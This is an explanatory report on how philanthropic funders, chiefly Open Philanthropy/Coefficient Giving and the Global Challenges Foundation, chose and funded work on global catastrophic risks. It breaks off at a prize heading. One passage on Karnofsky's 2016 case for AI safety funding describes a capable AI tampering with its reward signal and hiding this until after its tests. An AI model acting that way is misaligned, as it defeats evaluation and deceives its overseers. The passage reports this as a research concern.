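# How philanthropic funders have approached global catastrophic risk, from Open Philanthropy to the Global Challenges Foundation

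## What global catastrophic risks are and who pays to reduce them

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would do serious harm to people across the world. Common examples are nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, a very large volcanic eruption and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments run the armies, health agencies and space programmes that deal with parts of these dangers, but most independent research and advocacy on them depends on a few foundations and wealthy individuals. These funders disagree about which risks should come first, and about whether technical research, national policy or better global institutions would do most to reduce them.

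### A catastrophe and an extinction

One definition of a global catastrophe, given in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks*, is an event that would kill or seriously harm more than 10 per cent of humanity. The foundation, a Stockholm funder, adds that no precise definition is universally accepted and that an exact cut-off may not mean much. With about eight billion people alive, a pandemic that killed one person in ten would kill about 800 million. *No Place to Hide?* (2026), a study of how different regions would withstand global catastrophes, lists failing hospitals, missing workers, broken supply chains and famine among the knock-on effects. Still, more than seven billion people would be left to rebuild, and Europe recovered from the Black Death after losing around a third of its people.

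An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future potential. Extinction is the plain case, and it differs from the pandemic in more than the number of dead. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, writes the difference as a formula in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture:

W = E₀ ∫ e^(−ρt) u(cₜ) Sₜ dt

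Here W is expected welfare over all future time, u(cₜ) is the wellbeing that people get from consumption at time t, and ρ is the discount rate on later wellbeing. Sₜ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A pandemic lowers consumption for some years, after which consumption recovers, but extinction makes every later term zero.

In a 1984 passage quoted in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because survivors of the first could continue human history for perhaps a billion years. Bostrom, also a philosopher, put numbers on this argument.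 A billion people living on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, come to about 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation.

That calculation holds only if people not yet born count as much as the living. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so people who never exist lose nothing, and the harm of extinction is limited to the eight billion people who die. The case for spending something still holds up fairly well on this view. The Australian Treasury lecture cites the economist Charles Jones, whose work on existential risk from AI starts from what living people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Even with no weight on future generations, some versions of his model justify spending 1 per cent of GDP a year, and his baseline version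 justifies more than 8 per cent. These figures depend on an assumed chance of disaster, which nobody can measure.

The objection matters more when donors choose between risks. A donor who gives full weight to future people will prioritize threats that could kill everyone over disasters that would kill hundreds of millions but that humanity would survive. Bostrom worried that new research money would go to global catastrophic risks that pose little or no existential risk.

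Terminology adds to the confusion, because two funders can both report grants against global catastrophic risk and mean quite different things. Title 6 of the U.S. Code defines existential risk as only the potential for human extinction. Bostrom's definition also includes futures in which people survive but never recover, such as a small population scraping by in a wrecked ecosystem. Open Philanthropy, which became the largest funder of work on extreme AI risk, defined the milder term, "global catastrophic risk," narrowly. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a brief first look at the field, reserved the term for events bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course, so even the Second World War might not qualify.

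Nobody has a good estimate of how likely these catastrophes are. Open Philanthropy staff made a rough estimate for natural causes by counting five mass extinctions in about 540 million years, which is roughly one every 100 million years, or a one in a million chance per century. New technology has no such record, so figures that include it are judgements. Bostrom described 10 to 20 per cent for this century as typical among people who had examined the question, and the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at one in six. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Open Philanthropy consulted, pointed out that the published numbers are biased because people who think the risks are large are more likely to write about them.

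### Why private donors pay for what looks like government business

The usual explanation for private funding starts with why governments do too little. Human survival is what economists call a public good, in this case for the whole planet, because nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. Suppose a system for detecting new pathogens costs $10 billion and saves the world $100 billion in expected losses. A country that would bear 5 per cent of those losses would pay $10 billion for a $5 billion benefit. If it counts only its own benefit, it does better to wait for someone else to build the system, and so does every other country that would bear less than a tenth of the losses.

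The gap is wider because the people who stand to gain most from prevention are not yet born and cannot vote, pay taxes or bargain. Bostrom concludes that even a single world state might capture only a small fraction of the benefit, the part that goes to people now alive. So even if a treaty ended free-riding between countries, the present generation could still spend too little on protecting later ones. Leigh adds two pressures within each country. Companies profit from building powerful technology but earn much less from safeguards, whose benefits spill over to rivals, and ministers who prevent a disaster have nothing to show voters.

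A billionaire who pays for pathogen surveillance captures an even smaller share of the benefit than a state does, so these incentives alone don't explain why donors step in. But a donor who cares about strangers and people not yet born can act on that concern without persuading an electorate, and can accept a programme whose success will never be visible. That freedom also means that no voter or customer can correct a donor who chooses badly.

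Under this argument, governments would still spend something on these risks, but too little. On pandemics, they spend large sums. *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens* covers awards from January 2020 to December 2025, excluding COVID-19. The US National Institutes of Health committed the most, $3.1 billion, followed by the vaccine coalition CEPI with $1.2 billion and the European Commission with $976 million. *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, from Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's name since November 2025), gives a total of just over $260 million for that programme. The totals cover different years and different kinds of work, but private funders plainly contribute less than public ones.

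Supporters of private giving answer that public money mostly goes to less extreme risks. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their donations, holds that most government spending on health security does not target the most extreme pandemics. This is plausible, though Founders Pledge steers donations to such work and so has some interest in finding a gap. Governments do pay some attention to extreme risks. A 2022 US law requires a federal report on global catastrophic risk every ten years, though this requirement does not itself fund prevention. The Department of Homeland Security has published the first assessment, as Pielke reported in *Global Existential Risks*.

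### Four ways to give

A private foundation is a charity, usually funded by one donor or family, that makes grants from its own assets. In the United States, it must pay out about 5 per cent of those assets each year and stay out of election campaigns. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor takes a tax deduction when paying in and later recommends which charities should get the money. A limited liability company used for giving is an ordinary business that the donor controls. It can make grants, invest in firms and pay for lobbying, but the donor gets no tax deduction for putting money into it. A regranting body collects money from other donors and chooses the grants for them.

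The Ploughshares Fund, which supports work against nuclear weapons, is an early example of regranting. In 2014 it received $11 million from about 2,000 individuals and several large foundations and regranted roughly half, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Give Peace a Grant*.

A funder's legal form affects how much of its giving outsiders can see. American foundations must list their grants in public tax returns. A charity that hosts donor-advised funds reports its grants without saying whose account paid for them, and a private company does not have to disclose its grants. A single donor may use several of these forms, so one set of records can omit much of what that person gives.

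### Who entered and who left

The oldest funders came to the subject through nuclear weapons. Organisations that dealt with global catastrophic risks as a class arrived decades later and were tiny at first. In 2014 Open Philanthropy staff could name seven, and the two largest, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each had about $1.1 million a year. The main funders came and went in roughly this order:

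- The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, began its nuclear work in 1983.
- The MacArthur Foundation started in the early 1980s, as Benedict, Platz and Schlater recount in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, and announced in 2021 that it would leave after a last three-year project, according to Toma (2022).
- The Ploughshares Fund, also from the early 1980s, was with Carnegie one of the leaders that remained, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*.
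- The Skoll Global Threats Fund, which the former eBay president Jeff Skoll opened in 2009, gave mainly to climate work and closed in 2017.
- The Global Challenges Foundation dates from 2012, when the Swedish investor Laszlo Szombatfalvy endowed it, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*; it is still active and has issued a *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026*.
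- Open Philanthropy, with money chiefly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, started its AI risk programme in 2016, by the account of Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*.
- The Future of Life Institute received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 and a much larger gift in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, in 2021.
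- The Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised grants since 2019, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype.
- The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and collapsed that November along with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.
- Anthropic, the AI company, spent part of 2026 preparing for a possible sale of shares to the public, which would make it easier for its seven co-founders to act on their pledges to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

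Carnegie and MacArthur give from endowments whose donors died long ago. Most funders that have entered the field since 2009 rely on living donors whose fortunes come from one technology company or one cryptocurrency, so their budgets can rise or fall sharply with the price of that one asset.

### What outsiders can know

Much of the evidence about these funders comes from the funders themselves. They publish reasons for their funding decisions, which show what persuaded staff at the time, and lists of grants, which show where money went but seldom which applicants they turned down. Some also describe how they select grants. When a funder leaves a field, observers can compare the field before and after the money stopped. Surveys and interviews with researchers can reveal pressures that grant lists don't show, and reporters have investigated conflicts of interest.

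Funders' own accounts make it hard to judge how much each contributed to a success such as the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, under which the United States paid from the early 1990s to help Russia dismantle nuclear weapons. Kennette Benedict, who ran MacArthur's peace and security programme from 1991 to 2005, told the foundation's staff that experts with MacArthur support discussed the underlying idea with Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a gathering around 1992. Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a case study of the same programme, gives the Carnegie Corporation the most prominent part in spreading the idea. Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought the two senators together with the Harvard scholar Ashton Carter, while MacArthur paid for various other meetings. Both accounts can be true, but the case study acknowledges that its sources contain less about the slow effect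 of funding a research field for more than a decade, which is what most grants on catastrophic risk aim for.

Research on philanthropy in global health has gone further by interviewing people outside foundations as well as inside them. *Private capital in a public field* (2026) used such interviews to study philanthropic influence on Germany's global health policy. Interviewees said funders deliberately spread grants across advocacy groups, research institutions, UN agencies and think tanks, and some called the result a "self-sustaining industry". Interviews cannot measure how much influence the funders had.

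Comparable work on catastrophic risk is scarce. Campos and Schiff give the lack of scholarly attention as one reason for writing their handbook chapter on AI-risk philanthropy. Their chapter is not wholly independent, since Campos founded SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. On biosecurity, the only count of such work is in a comment Burston posted in 2026 on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to wherever it does most good. Burston had just submitted a paper on biosecurity grantmakers for peer review, and wrote that its literature search had found three articles or papers by independent authors in seven years. The paper does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, and without its search terms or its criteria for independence, the count is at best a rough indication.

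## How Open Philanthropy chose which risks to fund

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. GiveWell recommended charities whose programmes had good evidence behind them and could use more money, such as the Against Malaria Foundation. In 2011 it announced a side project, GiveWell Labs, for giving that could not meet that standard of proof. GiveWell's partner in the project was Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The partners renamed the project Open Philanthropy in August 2014, and it became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (2024), an article by Oehlsen, one of its managers. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 because it was working with more donors besides Good Ventures, as its chief executive, Alexander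 Berger, explained in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Open Philanthropy's staff thought that donors went wrong mainly in choosing a cause. Someone whose relative died of cancer may pick a cancer charity with great care and never ask whether the money would do more good against another disease. In *Strategic Cause Selection* (2012), staff guessed that the choice of cause accounts for most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do. So they began to investigate causes in stages. A shallow investigation meant background reading and interviews with experts, and a medium-depth one added a literature review, an outline strategy and sometimes a few trial grants. Staff have since looked at hundreds of causes, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms, according to Coefficient Giving's updated version of the article.

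### Three factors multiplied together

To compare problems as different as malaria and nuclear war, staff asked how much harm each one does (importance), how little others spend on it (neglectedness) and how much of it extra money would solve (tractability). The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours later wrote these criteria as ratios, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*:

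good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

The percentages cancel, which leaves good done divided by extra dollars.

Suppose two problems will each kill a million people, and raising spending on either by 1 per cent solves 0.02 per cent of it. The world spends $10 million a year on the first and $10 billion on the second. An extra $1 million raises spending on the first by 10 per cent, which solves 0.2 per cent of the problem and saves 2,000 lives. On the second, it raises spending by 0.01 per cent and saves two lives. The second problem would have to be a thousand times bigger, or a thousand times more tractable, for the donation to save as many lives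 there.

If the smaller budget grows sixfold, to $60 million, an extra $1 million raises it by only 1.7 per cent and saves about 333 lives. An extra dollar then does a sixth as much good as before, unless the problem has turned out to be worse or money has become more effective at solving it. The total good done still rises. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of spending does about the same amount of good, and a sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings.

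*Against neglectedness* objects that the formula is empty because its middle terms cancel, so any other quantity could replace them without changing the answer. One possible reply, found in Oehlsen's article, is that the three criteria are stand-ins for cost-effectiveness, for use when nobody can estimate it directly. On that view, the split is useful if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Spending usually is, but tractability often isn't, and 80,000 Hours calls it the hardest of the three to score.

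A more practical worry is that other funders may have stayed away for good reasons. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that low spending on a problem is no sign of missed opportunities if other funders share a donor's values and choose well. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. Free-riding between countries is one bad reason for neglecting catastrophic risks.

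The answer also depends on how broadly a donor defines the problem, because narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. For example, "global governance" looks crowded if it includes the United Nations' whole budget, but nearly empty if it means only treaties on catastrophic risks from AI.

### The ranking of 2014

In February 2014, Open Philanthropy staff published their first review of catastrophic risks as a class. They described the investigation as "rather cursory", since it consisted mainly of conversations with Carl Shulman and with Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Staff did not decide whether to fund measures against many risks at once, such as food stockpiles, or work on particular risks, though they felt they understood somewhat better what a donor could achieve with the second approach.

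Four months later Berger, then at GiveWell, ranked the candidates in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014). He rated catastrophic risks high on importance and neglectedness but low on tractability, because people have little experience of such events and a donor would struggle to know whether a grant had helped. His first choice was biosecurity, which covers pandemics, bioterrorism and dangerous biological research. The US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, but he knew of only one American foundation working on it. A modest grant might therefore influence a much larger public budget.

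Geoengineering, or climate engineering, came second, especially ways of cooling the planet quickly if climate change proved worse than expected. Berger's rough survey found about $10 million a year of support worldwide. He wanted research on how to govern the technology as well as on whether it would work, because even a small country might be able to afford to use it alone and start a conflict by doing so. AI came third, with much less conviction.

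Berger gave these reasons for ranking other risks lower:

| Risk | Reason |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Potential harm as extreme as for the top three, but foundations already gave tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Climate change, apart from geoengineering | US philanthropy already gave hundreds of millions of dollars a year |
| Asteroids | Roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of a possible global catastrophe in the next century, with NASA already on the case |
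| Large volcanic eruptions | Under a 1 per cent chance per century of one that causes major crop failures; little ability to predict one and none to prevent it |
| Antibiotic resistance | Unlikely to threaten civilisation, which managed without antibiotics until about 1940 |
| Geomagnetic storms | Conflicting expert views, from a blackout for a tenth of Americans to a global one lasting years |

The ranking depended heavily on work that others had already done, as the asteroid figure shows. An asteroid impact large enough that it could cause a global catastrophe has about a 1 in 700,000 chance of happening in any year, or 1 in 7,000 per century. NASA had tracked 93 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids of that size and found none on course to hit Earth. The remaining 7 per cent leaves a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per century.

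Berger also gave a general argument for ranking natural risks below man-made ones. If humanity had faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Since humans have lasted about that long, the natural risk is probably much lower. He admitted that this reasoning is weakened because only a species that survived could carry it out.

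Berger left nuclear weapons out of his top three because he thought other donors had the subject better covered, not because he thought them less dangerous. That judgement depended on those donors staying in the field, and one of them, the MacArthur Foundation, later decided to leave.

### How AI moved up

By early 2015, staff had stopped planning to commit large sums to a few causes in advance. Instead, they kept a longer list and looked for a high-priority cause that also offered an outstanding grant or a good person to hire. Open Philanthropy still put biosecurity first, partly because the subject was complex enough to need a full-time specialist. Its next priorities were AI, geoengineering, geomagnetic storms (still under investigation) and measures that cut across risks, including better ways to govern new technologies in general. Staff ranked risks lower if they were highly unlikely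 to cause massive disruption within a century, or if staff had not found as much useful work that still needed a funder.

In March 2016, a year later, Open Philanthropy narrowed the list to two focus areas under global catastrophic risks, biosecurity and AI. The 2015 update suggests that geoengineering was left out because so few people worked on it that a specialist would have had to persuade researchers to enter the field, and staff doubted whether this was wise. Staff had also said that few people worked on AI, but Karnofsky came to see this as a reason to enter that field, because a patient donor could help it grow.

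Holden Karnofsky made the case for funding work on AI risk in May 2016, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He focused on "transformative AI", which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of its arrival within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, but was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1 per cent. He argued that it could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it, or if a powerful system pursued a goal that its designers had specified badly. A few organisations worked on these dangers, but most were connected to effective altruism and they had little contact with mainstream AI researchers.

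Tractability had long been his biggest doubt, because work done in 2016 might be useless for systems built decades later with different methods. The 20-year estimate weakened that doubt, as did technical problems that researchers could already study. One was that a system that learns by maximising a reward signal might, if capable enough, tamper with the signal instead of doing its task. It might do so only after it had passed its tests.

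Karnofsky was warier of policy because he thought government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful at that point. He also feared that people paid to discuss misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which could lead to premature regulation. But he wanted institutions with policy expertise to study when regulation would make sense. He made a stronger case for technical research than for new laws or treaties.

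Karnofsky listed the ways he might be wrong, among them that he and his colleagues were in an "echo chamber" with their advisers and the effective altruism community. To test this, staff asked 35 AI researchers outside their circle to talk, and 25 did. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. But a few prominent researchers they thought likely to be sceptical declined, so the conversations probably made agreement look more common than it was.

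In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy later in 2016, Karnofsky described how his view of AI risk had changed. In 2012 he had published a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the main group then warning about AI. Few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments, and he assumed that experts had strong objections they hadn't bothered to write down. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people in the field and found that many of their colleagues were uninterested in the question but had no concrete reason to dismiss it. Then Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out and did not get the hostile reception he had predicted. A Future of Life Institute conference removed most of his remaining doubt, and he concluded that the subject had no established group of experts.

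This is unusually candid and is good evidence of what the organisation considered, but much weaker evidence of what decided the matter. In June 2014 Berger and Karnofsky had applied the same three criteria to AI and reached different conclusions, which the criteria could not settle. Berger was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers and expected AI to get less money than biosecurity or geoengineering. Karnofsky, in a note added to Berger's post, thought the stakes justified work even at a low probability of success. AI became the priority, and in 2026 Berger recalled that he had at first doubted whether the work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought.

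Open Philanthropy designed its process to give a few key individuals major influence. Between 2013 and 2015, its choices also converged with those of the effective altruism community on farm animals, biosecurity and AI. Karnofsky took this as a sign that the community had good judgement. A less sympathetic explanation could be that staff came to share the community's views by spending time with its members. Karnofsky, who shared a house with a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought his changing social circle had played a minor part. His written reasons would look much the same under either explanation. They also cover only his own thinking, not that of Moskovitz and Tuna, who provided the money.

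### Betting on long shots

Karnofsky thought the AI work was more likely than not to have no impact. Hits-based giving made this acceptable, because it is a policy of accepting that most grants will achieve little since a few may achieve a great deal. Suppose one $1 million grant is certain to prevent 500 deaths, and another has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 per cent chance of doing nothing. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* treats them as equally promising, since each prevents 500 deaths in expectation. Under the 2016 version of the policy, Open Philanthropy would consider projects that were more than 90 per cent likely to fail.

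A donor who doesn't insist on evidence or expert agreement can justify almost any grant. To guard against this, Coefficient Giving's staff look for people with strong records, require clear goals, and consider how much harm a grant would do if it went wrong. They also forecast the results of grants and check the forecasts later. Coefficient Giving admits that no one can say with certainty how to find a hit.

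Historical examples are weaker evidence for hits-based giving than they seem, because people remember the projects that worked. The Rockefeller Foundation's support for crop research led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's money led to the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky doubted that luck explained everything, since a handful of the largest foundations had produced so many successes, but a proper test has to include the failures as well. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to measure how often such bets succeed and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

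Such a count would be especially hard for catastrophic risks, because nobody can observe a disaster that a grant prevented. The hits that Coefficient Giving showcases are in protein design, housing reform and better conditions for farm animals. It lists its support for pandemic-preparedness advocacy after COVID-19 as a miss, since most of the proposed government funding never came through. In AI, its evidence of success is mostly that the field has grown. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows; cohorts now have around 100, and MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That is a real achievement in field-building, but it doesn't measure how much the risk has fallen.

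### Splitting money between worldviews

Open Philanthropy has never funded catastrophic risk reduction to the exclusion of causes such as malaria, as a donor might if it believed that the possible loss of the whole future outweighs everything else. Under its policy of worldview diversification, it puts substantial money behind each of several moral and factual outlooks that its staff find plausible. One favours evidence-backed help for the global poor, another favours helping farm animals, and a third favours reducing catastrophic risks.

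In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky began with the case against his own policy. By his figures, $100 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saved about one year of human life, while $100 spent on campaigns against battery cages bought the equivalent of 10,000 years of life for hens. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good if a hen's year counts as much as a person's, and none if hens don't suffer in any way that matters. The two causes are roughly equal only if the true moral weight of a hen falls within a narrow range. By this argument, one worldview is probably far better than the rest, and a donor who only wants to maximize expected good should put all their money behind their best guess.

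Karnofsky's main reply relied on diminishing returns. He guessed that, past a certain point, ten times as much money for a cause would accomplish only twice as much. A funder might have ten worldviews to consider and enough money to bring every one of them to that point. If funding the best one does five units of good and funding each of the others does one, spreading the money gives 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting all of it into the best gives 5 × 2 = 10. Concentrating the money does more good once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others, and Karnofsky acknowledged that his reasoning fails if one cause is better by orders of magnitude.

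Karnofsky made a moral argument for funding several causes that does not require comparing hens with people. Suppose people with different values had to agree on rules before knowing which of them would be rich. Each might accept a rule that the rich one must fund the others' causes too. On Karnofsky's assumptions, the rich person's money would do half as much for their favourite cause as it could have, and everyone else would gain a great deal. Funding several causes also gives an organisation trained staff in several fields, which is useful if it later changes its priorities.

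Dickens (2016), in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?*, argued that even the most promising causes are unlikely to show such rapidly diminishing returns, so a large foundation should choose a small number and concentrate on them. This is partly an empirical question, and the evidence since then has favored his view, at least for AI. In 2016 Karnofsky expected returns in a field like AI risk to diminish strongly above tens of millions of dollars a year over the next decade or so. Ten years later, Coefficient Giving is spending far more than that and says it still finds good opportunities. Decisions about how to split the money were rough in any case, and Karnofsky had no formal method for weighing worldviews. Staff funded each cause until the returns seemed to fall off sharply or the money would clearly do more elsewhere.

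### Why it sped up in 2026

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives two main reasons why the organisation now wants to spend quickly on AI. First, many experts expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, possibly within the next few years. The head of the organisation's grantmaking on AI safety and biosecurity, who wrote the piece, has also come to expect it sooner, partly because of rapid progress in AI capabilities and the rise of AI coding agents. Second, the organisation expects a wave of new donors. Groups that these donors may fund need time to hire and plan, so a grant today is worth more to them than the same sum in two years.

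Berger was slow to accept the first of these arguments. For several years he had half expected AI progress to slow down, but it did not. By March 2026 he thought people who predicted an early arrival had been much more accurate than he had. He added that investment bubbles also form when people extrapolate from a recent run of progress.

The three-factor formula provides a check on this reasoning. Coefficient Giving's commitments for AI safety, security and field-building were on course to be about six times as large in 2026 as in 2024. If the field's whole budget had grown as fast, importance and tractability would together have to rise sixfold for an extra dollar to do as much good as before. There is reason to think both have risen. Shorter AI timelines make it more valuable to finish safety work early, and Berger reported that more capable models had made safety experiments more tractable.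 Whether this amounts to a sixfold rise is a matter of judgement.

Berger also thinks funders can increase the supply of good projects. Some of the best grants became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or helped to create an organisation, and he wants more of this work and fewer fine comparisons between one extra dollar and another. Coefficient Giving as a whole has shifted in the same direction. It now gives more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, because problems that look hopeless can become tractable a few years later.

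The argument based on expected new donors is harder to judge. If they arrive, their money will make the field less neglected, so under the formula it is better to give before then. But some of them might have funded the same projects, which would make the counterfactual impact of today's grants smaller than it looks. Coefficient Giving concedes that nobody knows how much money will come, or when. If little does, groups that expanded to prepare for it will have larger payrolls and still depend on the same funder.

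## The Global Challenges Foundation and its search for better global governance

While Open Philanthropy compared risks to find those where a donor's money would achieve the most, the Global Challenges Foundation started from the institutions that are supposed to manage the risks. Its founder believed that sovereign states could not handle the gravest dangers under present arrangements, and that the world needed a better way to make decisions together. In 2016 the foundation offered $5 million to encourage people to design one.

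### An investor's view of catastrophe

Laszlo Szombatfalvy was born in Budapest in 1927. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, he gave up law to study art, which was then the least politically sensitive subject, became a professional illusionist, and fled to Sweden in 1956, the year of the Hungarian uprising. There he made a fortune on the stock market. Around 1980 he called Anders Wijkman of the Red Cross and offered to pay for a feature film against nuclear weapons and in favour of a new world order. Wijkman tried and failed to interest a director of Ingmar Bergman's standing. Szombatfalvy eventually set out his ideas in a short book, *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time* (2009), and in 2012 he gave SEK 500 million, roughly $75 million at the time, to create the foundation. He died in 2022.

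The book names four "mega-problems": climate change, other environmental damage, political violence and poverty. Its treatment of risk comes from Szombatfalvy's working life. An insurer multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, but he thought this rule failed for losses that money cannot repair. He gave the example of parents who borrow heavily to treat a daughter's rare illness. He thought they would probably still borrow if her chance of dying were a small fraction of what the doctors had said. For such losses, he cared about whether the probability was negligible. He used air travel as a guide, since there was about one crash per million flights and he thought nobody would accept one per thousand. The risks of climate change were far above what he considered negligible. In a survey he cited, experts on average put the chance that Greenland would lose nearly all its ice at 20 per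 cent, even with warming below 2.7°C.

This is a good argument for taking climate change seriously, but it gives a donor no way to choose between dangers. Once several losses count as irreparable and none is negligible, each seems to deserve almost any sacrifice. Szombatfalvy avoided the choice by looking for causes his four problems shared. He found three: population growth, poor public understanding of risk, and national states that are "far too sovereign". The foundation has worked mainly on the third.

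### From shared dangers to a shared authority

Szombatfalvy argued that global problems need global action, that global action needs global decisions, and that only a supranational body can make those decisions. No effective body of that kind existed. A donor who wants to act on this argument has to accept five premises:

1. The gravest risks cross borders.
2. States acting alone do too little about them.
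3. Existing institutions cannot make states do more.
4. Somebody can design a better system for making decisions.
5. A good design can win adoption.

The first is mostly right. Poverty fits least well. At the Brookings Institution's *How to Manage Global Catastrophic Risk* (2017), an event the foundation helped to pay for, Stewart Patrick of the Council on Foreign Relations questioned whether poverty belonged on the foundation's list. He saw it as an important background condition. A risk can also cross borders while only a few governments control it. Nine states own all the world's nuclear weapons, and by Szombatfalvy's figures, 11 countries and the European Union held 68 per cent of the world's population. For some risks, an agreement among a dozen governments might achieve most of what a world body could.

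The second premise is the strongest because it rests on free-riding between countries. Szombatfalvy added that the law treats much of the damage as a country's internal matter. This applies even when a government lets its forests burn and the carbon dioxide warms the whole planet.

He overstated the third premise. He was right that treaty talks drag on, that national interests shape the results and that nobody punishes a state for breaking its promises. He called the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit a fiasco. But when he announced the prize in 2016, he also cited the eradication of diseases and the stabilising of the ozone hole as proof of human ingenuity. Sovereign states achieved both through existing institutions, the World Health Organization for smallpox and the Montreal Protocol for ozone. He also wrote that nuclear negotiations had produced no results, although the United States and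 Russia had cut their arsenals deeply after the Cold War. It would be fairer to say that existing institutions can get states to act when the sacrifice is small or the agreement suits the most powerful states, and do badly otherwise.

### Strong enough to act, safe enough to trust

Szombatfalvy admitted that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced a detailed design for the system he wanted, but he did describe its main parts. A supranational assembly would decide global questions, international courts would settle disputes between countries, and a neutral law enforcement body would replace all national armed forces. States would continue to exist, but with less sovereignty. They would not have to be democracies, since that condition would rule out talks with countries such as China. The assembly would need "watertight" rules to prevent any state or group of states from using it to enrich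 itself at the expense of others.

It is hard to see how one design could meet all these requirements. A body that can make a nuclear power disarm has to be stronger than that power. Once the national armies are gone, nobody can resist a faction that captures this body. A world of separate states is inefficient, but it offers some protection, because one terrible government cannot ruin every country and people can escape it by crossing a border, as Szombatfalvy himself escaped a dictatorship.

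The foundation's first big risk report, Armstrong and Pamlin's *12 Risks with infinite impact* (2015), includes this danger as "future bad global governance", one of the twelve. A world tyranny that nobody could overthrow would also meet Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, even if it killed nobody. Szombatfalvy proposed that if no watertight design can be found, people should compare the risks of the best available design with the risks of keeping fully sovereign states, and choose the safer option. That is sensible, but nobody knows how to estimate either set of risks, and the harm from either choice could be irreparable.

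A donor who takes the worry seriously would probably prefer bodies with narrow powers. Szombatfalvy allowed for this when he suggested that a supranational organisation for climate alone might come first. At the Brookings event Kemal Derviş, a former head of the UN Development Programme, outlined two councils, one for security and one for economic, social and environmental affairs. Each would replace vetoes with weighted votes. He wanted two because military strength might be a reasonable basis for weighting votes on security but makes little sense for the environment. Dividing the powers would also make it harder for one faction to capture them all.

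The fifth premise is the weakest. A treaty binds only the states that accept it. An amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so those five would have to agree to give up their veto. Szombatfalvy thought that a global legal order was in every nation's interest, partly because it would save money on defence, and that leaders would act once the public understood the risks.

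However, a country can gain from a world with rules and gain still more by exempting itself, which is the same free-riding that made the second premise convincing. A better design does little to persuade governments that aren't ready to give up national advantage for the common good. If they were ready, ordinary negotiations would already work much better and there would be less need for a new system. The League of Nations and the United Nations each came after a world war, and Derviş doubted that anyone could reset the global system from scratch without the kind of catastrophe that reform is supposed to prevent.

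One way around this is to start without the great powers. The International Criminal Court began work in 2002 although the United States, Russia and China had not joined. But a court or assembly created this way has the least power over the countries that own most of the weapons and emit most of the greenhouse gases.

### The New Shape Prize

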